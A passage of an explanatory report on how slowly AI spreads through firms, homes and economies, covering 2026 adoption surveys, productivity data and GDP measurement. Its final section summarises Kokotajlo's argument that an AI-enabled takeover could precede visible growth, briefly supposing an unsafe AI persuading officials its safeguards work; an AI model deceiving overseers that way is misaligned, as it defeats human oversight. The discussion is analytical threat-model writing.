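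The time needed to prove that an AI is safe varies, as learning time does, and depends on how much risk a society accepts before the evidence is complete. Regulators might also accept simulations or counts of minor accidents as evidence, which need far fewer miles of driving. These choices could shorten the delay by decades, but a better AI does not guarantee that anyone will make them.

### Robots that build robots

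The case for fast spread is hardest to make for physical work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could transform physical work too, in three stages.

AI would first direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories built with today's physical technology could double in number about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last estimate is by far the most speculative, since it is based partly on how fast living things reproduce.

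The first stage could affect households soonest because it needs no robots. An office worker who had never repaired a boiler might do it with an AI watching through a camera and telling him which valve to close. This would ease the shortage of skilled fitters that limited the heating company. But advice doesn't speed up travel or manual work, so if these take half the time of each repair, even perfect guidance can at most double the number of repairs per worker. A tenfold increase would require many more workers, better equipment or a complete redesign of the job.

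The one-year doubling time for robots is demanding but not absurd. In rich countries, buildings and equipment are worth very roughly three years of output. If people turned all their output into new buildings and machines, the stock would grow by about a third in a year and double in about two and a half years, ignoring wear. For the stock to double in one year, each dollar of it would have to produce about three times as much as it does today. Robots that work day and night might achieve this, because a shortage of workers would no longer leave machines idle.

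Even so, repeated doubling takes time to reach everyone. If a stock of one million capable robots doubled every year, there would be about a billion after ten years and one for every person on Earth after thirteen. If half of the factories' output went to households and half to making more robots, the stock would grow by 50% a year and take about 22 years to reach one per person. The fastest expansion therefore leaves the least for ordinary people in the early years. Britain's investment in mills during Engels' pause created a similar conflict, though a robot economy might grow quickly enough to keep the wait short.

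Energy sets a physical limit. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, and about 90,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface. If energy use doubled each time the number of robots did, it would equal all of that sunlight after about twelve doublings. Society would meet other limits long before then, including copper, land, waste heat and opposition from people who live near mines.

These physical limits leave room for an economy hundreds of times larger than today's, so they do not guarantee a long gap. Delays are more likely at the start, when robots still need human-built factories, spare parts and permission to operate. Forethought's estimates cover how fast robot production might grow once AI can run almost all of it, and are much less informative about how long it will take to reach that point.

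### Forecasts of how long the gap will last

Forecasters usually define the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for differently. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has worked with the AI Futures Project, gives one of the clearest definitions in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He measures the time from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten.

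He compares AI to the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most jobs after it had become invaluable for them. He halves this figure because AI has so far spread faster. An AGI could also handle its own adoption, for example by connecting itself to a company's systems and training the staff. He expects regulation to cause most of any delay beyond three years, but notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo by only about five years.

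Alexander also gives even odds that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of reaching AGI. Since his estimate for diffusion is ten years, *My AI Opinions* predicts that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading. Even a leading advocate of fast progress therefore expects AI's capability to be far ahead of its use for a time.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report median forecasts from a large survey of AI researchers: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap more likely shows how strongly people react to wording than how slowly they expect AI to spread, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues explain that the later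 milestone also requires economic deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption for both milestones.

The expectations in the table start and end at different points, so a smaller number does not always mean that daily life will change faster. For example, trillions of dollars in AI revenue could come mainly from offices while homes and schools change little.

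| Forecaster | Stated expectation | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades until transformative economic and social effects | Products, firms, habits and laws have to change, and each takes time, as with earlier general-purpose technologies |
| Lambert | A fifty-year process, now in its first five years | AI spreads like an industrial revolution, and most of its benefits reach households indirectly |
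| Amodei | One or two years, possibly five, from a "country of geniuses" to trillions of dollars in revenue | Customers adopt AI faster than any earlier technology but still need time to approve and install it |
| Patel | Very little delay once AI matches human workers, which he expects in a decade or two | Such an AI learns on the job, so companies can take it on more easily than a person |
| Alexander | A 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten, from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does half | AI helps to organise its own adoption, and regulation is the main brake |

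## How much AI is used in firms, homes and countries in 2026

In 2026 surveys, the share of businesses that use AI ranges from about a fifth to more than three-quarters, mostly because of differences in how surveyors word the question and whom they ask. Findings on how much has changed vary less. About two-thirds of executives use AI for an hour a week or less, and most have seen no effect on their firm's sales per employee or staff numbers. Researchers know far less about AI's effects at home.

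### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Each survey goes to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses on its panel, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Bureau's data, reports that 17.3% of businesses answered yes in November 2025 and 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. In health care and social assistance the share was 27.6%. The field is known for caution, but a clinic counts as a user even if it only drafts letters with a chatbot.

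Earlier Census figures are not comparable because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then extended the question to any business function, so a bakery that used AI only for its accounts could answer yes. Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, shows the two versions as separate series, because joining them would make the change in wording look like a burst of adoption.

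The rise since November 2025 is fast by historical standards. If every firm eventually adopts AI and use follows a logistic curve at the same speed, half of American firms will use it by about the end of 2028, and the climb from 10% to 90% will take about nine years. But a curve fitted to less than a year of data can't show where adoption will stop. Firms' expectations are some guide to the next few months. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did, according to a government study reported by TechInformed. In 2023, firms had expected more use than there was.

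The British government's survey, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), found faster growth. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April, and 32% used at least one AI technology, up from 16% a year earlier (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). Use was highest in information and communication, at 61%. The share of businesses that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38%.

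*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. Working with central banks and a university, the researchers asked senior executives the same questions at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of the firms used AI. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives the share as 78% in the United States and 59% in Australia.

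A revised version of the study followed in October 2026. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that it covers almost 9,000 executives in seven countries and puts AI use at 78%. The rise from 69% does not show how quickly use grew, because the added countries may account for part of it and the 78% comes from an article that promotes a training course.

### Why the estimates differ so much

In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms used AI, while Yotzov and colleagues found a share more than four times as high. One reason for the gap is that most firms are small, and small firms use AI less than large ones. In the Census data for October 2026, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

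*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that 18% of US firms use AI, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. For example, if a town has nine shops with four employees each and a factory with 64, and only the factory uses AI, then 10% of the town's firms use AI but 64% of its workers are employed by a firm that does. The weighted figure is a better guide to how many people work for an employer that uses AI, though many of them may never use it themselves.

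The surveys also differ in what they count as AI use. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks. Yotzov and colleagues asked about several technologies, including text generation, image creation and data processing with machine learning. Text generation was the most common, used by 41% of firms. At least 28% of firms therefore counted as users only because of some other technology, such as software that predicts how much stock a shop will sell.

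Survey estimates of AI use also depend on who answers. A finance director may know of an experiment in another department that a clerk filling in a government form doesn't. People interested in AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025 and finds about 18% adoption when businesses answer, 41% when individuals report their own use at work, and a much higher figure when senior leaders answer.

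Estimates for Britain differ even more widely, as the table shows. The figures come from the two studies already described and from Ingham, CMS's *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026), ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*, TechRadar's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* and ITPro's *UK small businesses are charging ahead on AI adoption*.

| Who collected the data | Firms covered | What counts as use | Share |
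|---|---|---|---|
| Capital on Tap, a credit card company | Small and medium-sized firms in its own data | Paying for an AI tool | 12.8% |
| UK government | 3,503 businesses | At least one AI technology | 32% |
| Office for National Statistics (ONS) | Businesses with ten or more employees | Using AI | 35% |
| Simply Business, an insurance broker | Small businesses | Using AI | 47% |
| British Chambers of Commerce | UK firms | Actively using AI | 54% |
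| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms whose senior executives replied | At least one AI technology | 71% |
| Intuit, an accounting software company | Small firms | Using AI regularly | 88% |

The card company's figure doesn't count use of free chatbots. Intuit's may be too high if it drew its sample from firms that already use accounting software, since such firms are more likely to try AI. The government and ONS figures are the safest to use for British firms as a whole, and they agree closely even though their samples differ.

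### How much people use it

More than two-thirds of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* used AI in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 28% did not use AI at all and another 41% used it for up to an hour. Average use had risen by about half since early 2025. Executives are not typical workers, though, and a programmer may use AI all day.

Gallup found that 52% of American employees used AI at work in May 2026, up from 21% in 2023, according to 24 Chasa. Daily use is much rarer. In a global survey by the accounting firm PwC, cited by a Business Standard columnist, 14% of workers used generative AI every day and 6% used agents.

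British firms mostly use AI for simple jobs. Ingham reports that text generation is especially common, and that 81% of firms that use or plan to use AI do so for administration. Only 14% of businesses considered their AI tools highly or critically important. In the ONS data, the share of firms using AI almost tripled between late 2023 and mid-2026, but CMS points out that the number of AI technologies they used stayed about the same.

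Some small firms seem to be using AI more deeply. In August 2026, the bank Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 owners who had completed its American training programme for small businesses. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), the share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42%. Still, only 18% of users had fully integrated AI into their main operations. Because these owners chose to take a business course, they are probably keener on new methods than most.

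Financial companies have gone further, but they keep people in charge of decisions. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, surveyed 196 firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% already used AI agents, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to make payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers.

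### How half the workforce can save only 1% of its time

The effect of AI on a workforce depends on three numbers:

total time saved = share of workers who use AI × share of their hours spent using it × time saved per hour of use

Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, and 50 of them use AI for 3.2 of those hours, or 8% of their time. If each hour of use saves 15 minutes, their 160 hours of use save 40 hours. That is 1% of the 4,000 hours that all 100 people work (50% × 8% × 25%).

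| Workers who use AI | Hours of use a week | Minutes saved per hour of use | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 15 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 15 | 1% |
| 100% | 3.2 | 15 | 2% |
| 50% | 16 | 15 | 5% |
| 100% | 16 | 30 | 20% |

If everyone in the office used AI, but for no longer than current users do, the saving would only double. The large gain in the last row requires people to use AI for two-fifths of the week and to save more from each hour of use.

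Some workers report much larger savings. LSE and Protiviti's *AI at work* (2026) surveyed 3,001 professional employees from March to May. It found that 74% used AI at work, and users said it saved them an average of 19% of the week, or 7.6 hours of a 40-hour week. If each hour of use saved 15 minutes, they would have to use AI for about 30 hours a week to save that much. They may save more per hour, but they may also overestimate the savings, as the experienced programmers in the 2025 experiment did when AI had slowed them down.

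If the reported saving is accurate, it gives users only about two more hours of free time a week, because those in the survey put 72% of the time they saved into other work.

Britain's civil service survey for 2025, which had 343,961 respondents, suggests a smaller saving across a whole workforce. HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that 27% of officials said AI saved them at least an hour a week. If each of those officials saved two hours of a 37-hour week and the rest saved nothing, the total saving would be about 1.5% of working time. In a separate government trial of an AI tool called Redbox, officials finished some tasks faster, such as research, but took longer over others, including data analysis.

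### From saved time to output

Many firms that use AI believe it helps, but few report a large gain. In the British government survey, half of the firms that had adopted AI reported a modest increase in productivity. About 24% said their costs had fallen, 9% said their costs had risen, and 64% had seen no immediate effect on costs.

In *Firm Data on AI*, 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain over those three years was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year, according to Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*. 24 Chasa reports that in the October revision AI added 0.2% to annual productivity growth, about twice as much. The larger sample may again explain part of the difference.

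These results are less contradictory than they look, because Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee. An office manager who writes letters faster may reasonably tell a government interviewer that her firm has become more productive, even though it sells no more than before. Sales per employee is the stricter test and is closer to what could eventually raise pay or lower prices, but it can miss better service that customers don't pay extra for.

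Other studies find clearer gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives and found positive effects on labour productivity that varied between sectors. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that AI adoption was correlated with higher labour productivity. The correlation was strongest for image recognition and process automation, so the chatbots that most firms start with may not be the most productive kind of AI. Neither study settles how much of the gain AI caused, because the executives had to guess what would have happened without it, and more productive firms may adopt AI sooner.

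Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only about 30%, with no matching increase in downloads (MIT Sloan, September 2026). At the 180% figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Deciding what to build, testing it and approving it are still bottlenecks. The lack of extra downloads suggests another limit, since people don't have more time for new apps just because developers can make them faster. Some of the extra code may also have improved existing software in ways that downloads don't measure. But if users had benefited a great deal, more downloads would be one of the first signs.

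Weak results so far are consistent with the J-curve, in which hidden investment delays the gains, but also with a technology that adds little. Executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the gain they reported for the last three. That average comes from a minority who expect gains, since @IT reports that 60% expect no effect.

### Jobs

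Few firms have changed the size of their workforce because of AI. More than 90% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on employment over three years. In Goldman Sachs's survey, 84% of owners who used AI had seen no change, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some. The Next Web, citing ONS data, reports that 4% of British firms using AI had reduced their headcount.

Managers have expected more job cuts than they made. In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's annual survey expected AI to reduce employment at their organisation within a year. A year later, about half that share reported a reduction, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). Yet 39% now expect cuts in the coming year. Executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* predict that AI will lower employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expect it to raise employment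 by 0.5%.

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official earnings records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, including teaching, accountancy and software development. By the end of 2024, chatbots had not measurably changed earnings or recorded hours in any of these occupations, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

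Danish chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and only 3 to 7% of the productivity gain reached their pay. For someone who earns $40,000 a year, a 3% gain is worth $1,200. If 5% of that reached her pay, she would earn about $60 more a year. Denmark's wage agreements may slow changes in pay, and the study ended before agents could do long tasks. The study is strong evidence that millions of people can take up chatbots without wages changing quickly, but it is weaker evidence about the systems of 2026.

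American evidence on young workers is more worrying. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many employers. In their August 2026 update, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In their original paper, the gap remained when they compared workers at the same firm and left out computing jobs. Older workers in the same occupations fared much better.

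Others doubt that AI caused much of the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired unusually many people just before. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University reported no clear disruption from AI. It found that the mix of occupations in the American workforce had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than when computers and the internet arrived.

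Both findings could be right. Suppose young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of all workers, and their employment falls by 19%. Even if none of them found other work, total employment would fall by less than 0.4%. That would be hard to see in national figures, but it would matter a great deal to a graduate who couldn't get a first job in programming. The comparison between exposed and unexposed jobs is suggestive, but better evidence would be that firms cut junior hiring after they adopted AI while similar firms without it did not.

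### AI at home

Many people use chatbots at home, mostly to look things up or get help with writing. *AI Adoption tells Two separate Stories* cites a Brookings Institution survey of 1,163 Americans, published in November 2025, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. About three-quarters of them used it to search or browse the web.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, classified about a million ChatGPT conversations. By the middle of that year, more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work. Nearly 80% of all conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. The 70% figure counts every message equally, though a message about a birthday present may matter less than one about a contract.

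Young people also use AI more than older people. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Lack of internet access explains little of this gap, because 87% of the older group used the internet. 43% of older adults said they saw no need for AI, while only 12% mentioned a lack of skills.

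Nobody appears to have measured how much time AI saves a whole country on household chores, or to have run a trial that gave AI to some families and not to others and compared their housework over a year. Web browsing records can show that someone spent less time searching for a recipe, but not whether dinner was ready earlier.

The American Time Use Survey, in which people describe how they spent the previous day, shows no large drop in time spent on housework. In 2024, women who did housework on a given day spent an average of 2.7 hours on it, the same as in 2022. Men spent 2.3 hours, slightly more than before. The survey doesn't record which tools people used, so it couldn't attribute a drop to AI, but it would show if chores had suddenly started to take half as long.

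Chatbots might save little time on housework. If a father spends 19 hours a week on housework and a chatbot plans the family's meals in two minutes instead of fifteen, he saves 13 minutes, or about 1% of the total. He still has to shop, cook and wash up. An agent that ordered the groceries could save him more, but no survey yet shows how many households regularly let one do this.

Self-driving taxis are among the few forms of AI that do a physical task for the public, and they reach few people. In February 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, was providing about 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, or roughly 57,000 a day. Americans make hundreds of millions of journeys daily. Still, the service may already have changed daily life considerably for a person in Phoenix who can't drive.

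### Differences between countries

The share of people who use AI varies widely even among rich countries. In early 2026, 43% of American workers and about 36% of British workers used generative AI for their job, according to comparable surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by the ONS. Rates were lower in France, Germany and Italy. In the European Union, about 15% of people used AI at work in 2025, but only 8.4% did in Bulgaria, according to Eurostat figures reported in 24 Chasa. The Eurostat and St. Louis figures may count different groups of people, so they should not be compared directly.

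Microsoft estimates AI use worldwide from activity on its devices, adjusted for how common those devices are in each country. In its figures for the second half of 2025, 16.3% of working-age people had used a generative AI product. The share was 24.7% in richer countries, which the company calls the Global North, and 14.1% elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share at 64%, followed by Singapore at 61%. The United States, home to most of the best-known AI companies, was at only about 28%.

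That American figure is well below the 43% of workers in the St. Louis survey. Microsoft's denominator includes people without jobs, and its estimate depends on how well it can infer activity on phones and computers made by other companies. Its ranking of countries is probably more useful than the exact percentages. The ranking suggests that a country can use AI widely without building leading models itself, since the UAE and Singapore rank high but mostly rely on foreign ones.

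Anthropic measures the amount of use instead of the number of users. Its 2025 index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use per working-age person scores 1. Israel scored 7, the United States 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, a working-age American used Claude about 13 times as much as a working-age Indian. A country with 1% more income per person tended to have about 0.7% more use per working-age person.

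The gap between rich and poor countries looks much wider in the amount of Claude use than in Microsoft's figures for the number of AI users. This resembles the shallow use of earlier technologies that Comin and Mestieri found in poor countries. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because Claude is only one product, costs money for heavy users and is unavailable in some countries, including China. A fair test would track how much people in rich and poor countries use all the main AI systems over several years.

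Many people cannot use AI tools at all. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. About 666 million people had no electricity at home in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank and its partner agencies. A farmer among them might benefit from free advice about a crop disease, but first she needs a phone, somewhere to charge it and a connection she can afford.

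## What economic statistics and AI benchmarks can show about the gap

Whether AI seems to have changed the economy depends partly on what economists measure. Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, can leave out large gains to consumers. It can also rise because companies build data centres, even if people's lives at home stay the same. High benchmark scores tend to make AI systems seem ready for work they cannot yet do.

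### The price of light

In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus wanted to know how much light people could get for an hour's work at different times in history. He burned 20 pounds of wood and measured its light with a photographer's meter. The fire lasted three hours, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. He then lit a Roman lamp, which burned all day on an eggcup of sesame oil and gave better light.

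HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives his estimates for 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes.

| Period | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Paleolithic | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 13 minutes |
| 1992 | Less than half a second |

Price statistics missed the fall in the price of light. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) explains that, by the method statisticians use for GDP, the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, while the price per lumen-hour fell more than a hundredfold. Nordhaus concluded in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

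The error arises when people switch to a new product. Suppose a family spends $10 a month on candles, then switches to electricity and gets ten times as much light for the same $10. A statistician who follows the price of candles until the switch, and the price of electricity afterwards, records no change, although light has become 90% cheaper. Three such switches would hide a thousandfold fall in the price of light. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so an index that misses these falls makes growth look too slow.

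If a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month for three years while the model improves enormously, the price index may show no change unless statisticians adjust it for quality.

However, even a huge error in one price may have little effect on measured living standards. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent a steady 0.72% of its GDP on light for 300 years. If people always spend a share s of their income on something, and its price falls to 1/R of what it was, their real income rises by a factor of

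R^s.

With s at 0.0072 and R between 900 and 1,600, real income rises by about 5%, so the error Nordhaus found lowered measured living standards by about that much over two centuries. Equitable Growth makes a similar calculation for the 162,000-fold fall in price since ancient Babylon and says it made people 90% richer, but its figures give 9%. Likewise, an AI service that takes up 1% of a family's budget could become a thousand times better and raise the family's real income by only 7%.

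### What people would accept to give up AI

Free services are even harder to measure in GDP, because they have no price for statisticians to adjust. Economists can instead estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay for it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for one month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

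P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)).

Here p is the offer in dollars, and α and β are the numbers that best fit the answers. Half of users would accept an offer of e^(−α/β) dollars, so this is the value to the median user. The average value is the area, from $0 to $500, under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer. Multiplying that average by the number of users and by twelve months gives the yearly consumer surplus.

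| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value to a user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Value to the median user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from the higher average value per user, $19 billion from the larger number of users, and $5 billion from the interaction between the two. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so new users accounted for all the growth since then.

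These sums are far larger than what consumers pay for such tools, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues put at $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025. The surplus rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, or about 0.2% of the roughly $31 trillion American economy. For comparison, Collis estimates in a set of slides that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from 2004 to 2017, and that improvements in smartphones added 0.63 points. By this measure, AI is already a substantial consumer product, but not an unprecedented one.

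The average depends heavily on the roughly 12% of users who refused even $500, who account for about $60 of the $124.50. The offers were hypothetical, so nobody had to go a month without a chatbot. The average would be about $185 if those users would have held out for $1,000, and about $100 if half of them would have accepted a real offer of $100. Nearly half of all the users also used AI at work, so part of what they valued may already be in GDP through their employers' output.

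The median is a better guide to daily life. The typical user values all these tools at $11.48 a month, or about $138 a year, which is less than 0.2% of the average household's spending. Such a low value suggests that the tools have not transformed most users' lives, although people may undervalue a tool they have only begun to use. The median has also risen quickly, from $0.52 in a smaller survey in December 2024. Yet Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion for 2024, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). If both figures are right, a small group of enthusiasts enjoyed nearly all the benefit that year.

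### Data centres and imported computers

GDP can also rise because of AI before anyone benefits from using it. Economists add it up as

GDP = C + I + G + X − M,

where C is household spending, I is investment, G is government spending on goods and services, X is exports and M is imports. A new data centre adds to investment as soon as builders put it up, even if its computers never do anything useful.

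This effect has been large in the United States. Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026). TD Economics' *AI in Canada* reports that American investment in information-processing equipment, adjusted for inflation, was about 28% higher at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. The report attributes most of the early productivity gains from AI to this spending.

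Canadian purchases of computer equipment also rose 28% in the first half of 2026, but Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) economists found that 75% of the equipment came from abroad, Global News reports. If a Canadian company spends $100 million on servers and imports $75 million worth of them, Canadian GDP rises by at most $25 million, because GDP calculations subtract imports. It rises by less if the Canadian-made servers contain foreign parts. RBC concluded that the overall effect of AI on Canadian GDP had been neutral.

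Two countries can therefore buy the same computers and record different growth, depending on where the computers were made. The United States also subtracts imports when calculating GDP, and many advanced chips come from Taiwan. If Furman's 90% includes spending on imports, it overstates how much the boom added to American output. In either country, the arrival of the servers doesn't immediately change a family's commute or housework.

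### Productivity in 2026

Investment spending inflates GDP, so GDP is less misleading when economists also look at output per hour. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That increase is close to the long-run average of about 2%.

Growth looked stronger in the quarter itself. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), because output grew while hours hardly changed. But these figures are preliminary. In the same release, the Bureau revised second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, and that change of 0.7 percentage points is larger than many estimates of AI's entire effect.

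In February 2026 The Economist estimated how much AI could have added. The share of working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. If AI makes people 15 to 30% more productive during those hours, output per hour rises by

1.6% × 15% = 0.24%, or 1.6% × 30% = 0.48%.

The magazine rounded this to between a quarter and half a percentage point a year and called it "almost certainly too generous", because the estimate assumes that workers make productive use of all the time they save. Even half a point would account for less than a quarter of the latest year's growth.

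Other changes could explain much of the rest. Tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is low, which raises the average even if nobody becomes more productive. A fall in temporary employment had a similar effect. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity growth was close to zero after excluding the effect of investment.

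The timing of productivity growth isn't clear evidence of an AI effect either. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT's release. Growth in the latest year was slightly below the average since late 2019. The official figures show no visible surge from AI, though hidden investment of the kind behind the J-curve could be depressing them.

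Forecasts disagree even more than explanations of the past. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) cites estimates that AI will add between 0.07 and about 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth. The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting the labour cost of those tasks by 27% would save about 1.2% of all labour costs. Because labour is only part of the cost of production, the productivity gain is about 0.7% over the decade.

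The optimistic forecasts assume that AI affects more tasks, keeps improving, or speeds up research. An extra percentage point of growth a year would raise output by about 10% over ten years, compared with Acemoglu's 0.7%. In a single year, the two forecasts differ by less than 1 percentage point, and ordinary revisions to the data could hide most of that difference.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 (Epoch AI). Cunningham notes that thirteen do not discuss consumer surplus. Even if one of these thirteen predicts GDP perfectly, it could therefore miss much of what households gain from free services.

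Higher productivity also does not necessarily benefit workers. Average hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as much as output per hour. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Some of the gap between pay and productivity may come from using different price indexes, as it did in the dispute over Engels' pause. Still, productivity alone would overstate how much the average worker gained that year.

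### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Economic growth might also come too late to serve as a warning of advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued this in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He was responding to people who used world output to judge when transformative AI would arrive and how abruptly.

The best-known such measure comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At a more normal 3%, it takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean faster growth than the world has ever seen. In such a takeoff, weaker AI systems would already be making people much richer before the strongest ones appeared.

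Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters most is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. One set of AI abilities would cause that and another would speed up economic growth, each after its own delay. The two might not happen together, and he thinks the point of no return would probably come first.

One reason is that an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth the price to a political faction that wants one brilliant strategist, but would be too expensive for any employer to use in place of ordinary workers. Another is that a political or military takeover might not require the factories, new products and competition with established firms that growth does. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI secret, so it would add nothing to ordinary trade. In a milder scenario, an unsafe AI would only have to help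 persuade officials that its safeguards worked, which they might already want to believe.

Kokotajlo also points out that by 1700, European empires dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world output still seemed to be following its old trend. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. For people in the conquered countries, the decisive events had happened long before anyone could have seen them in world GDP.

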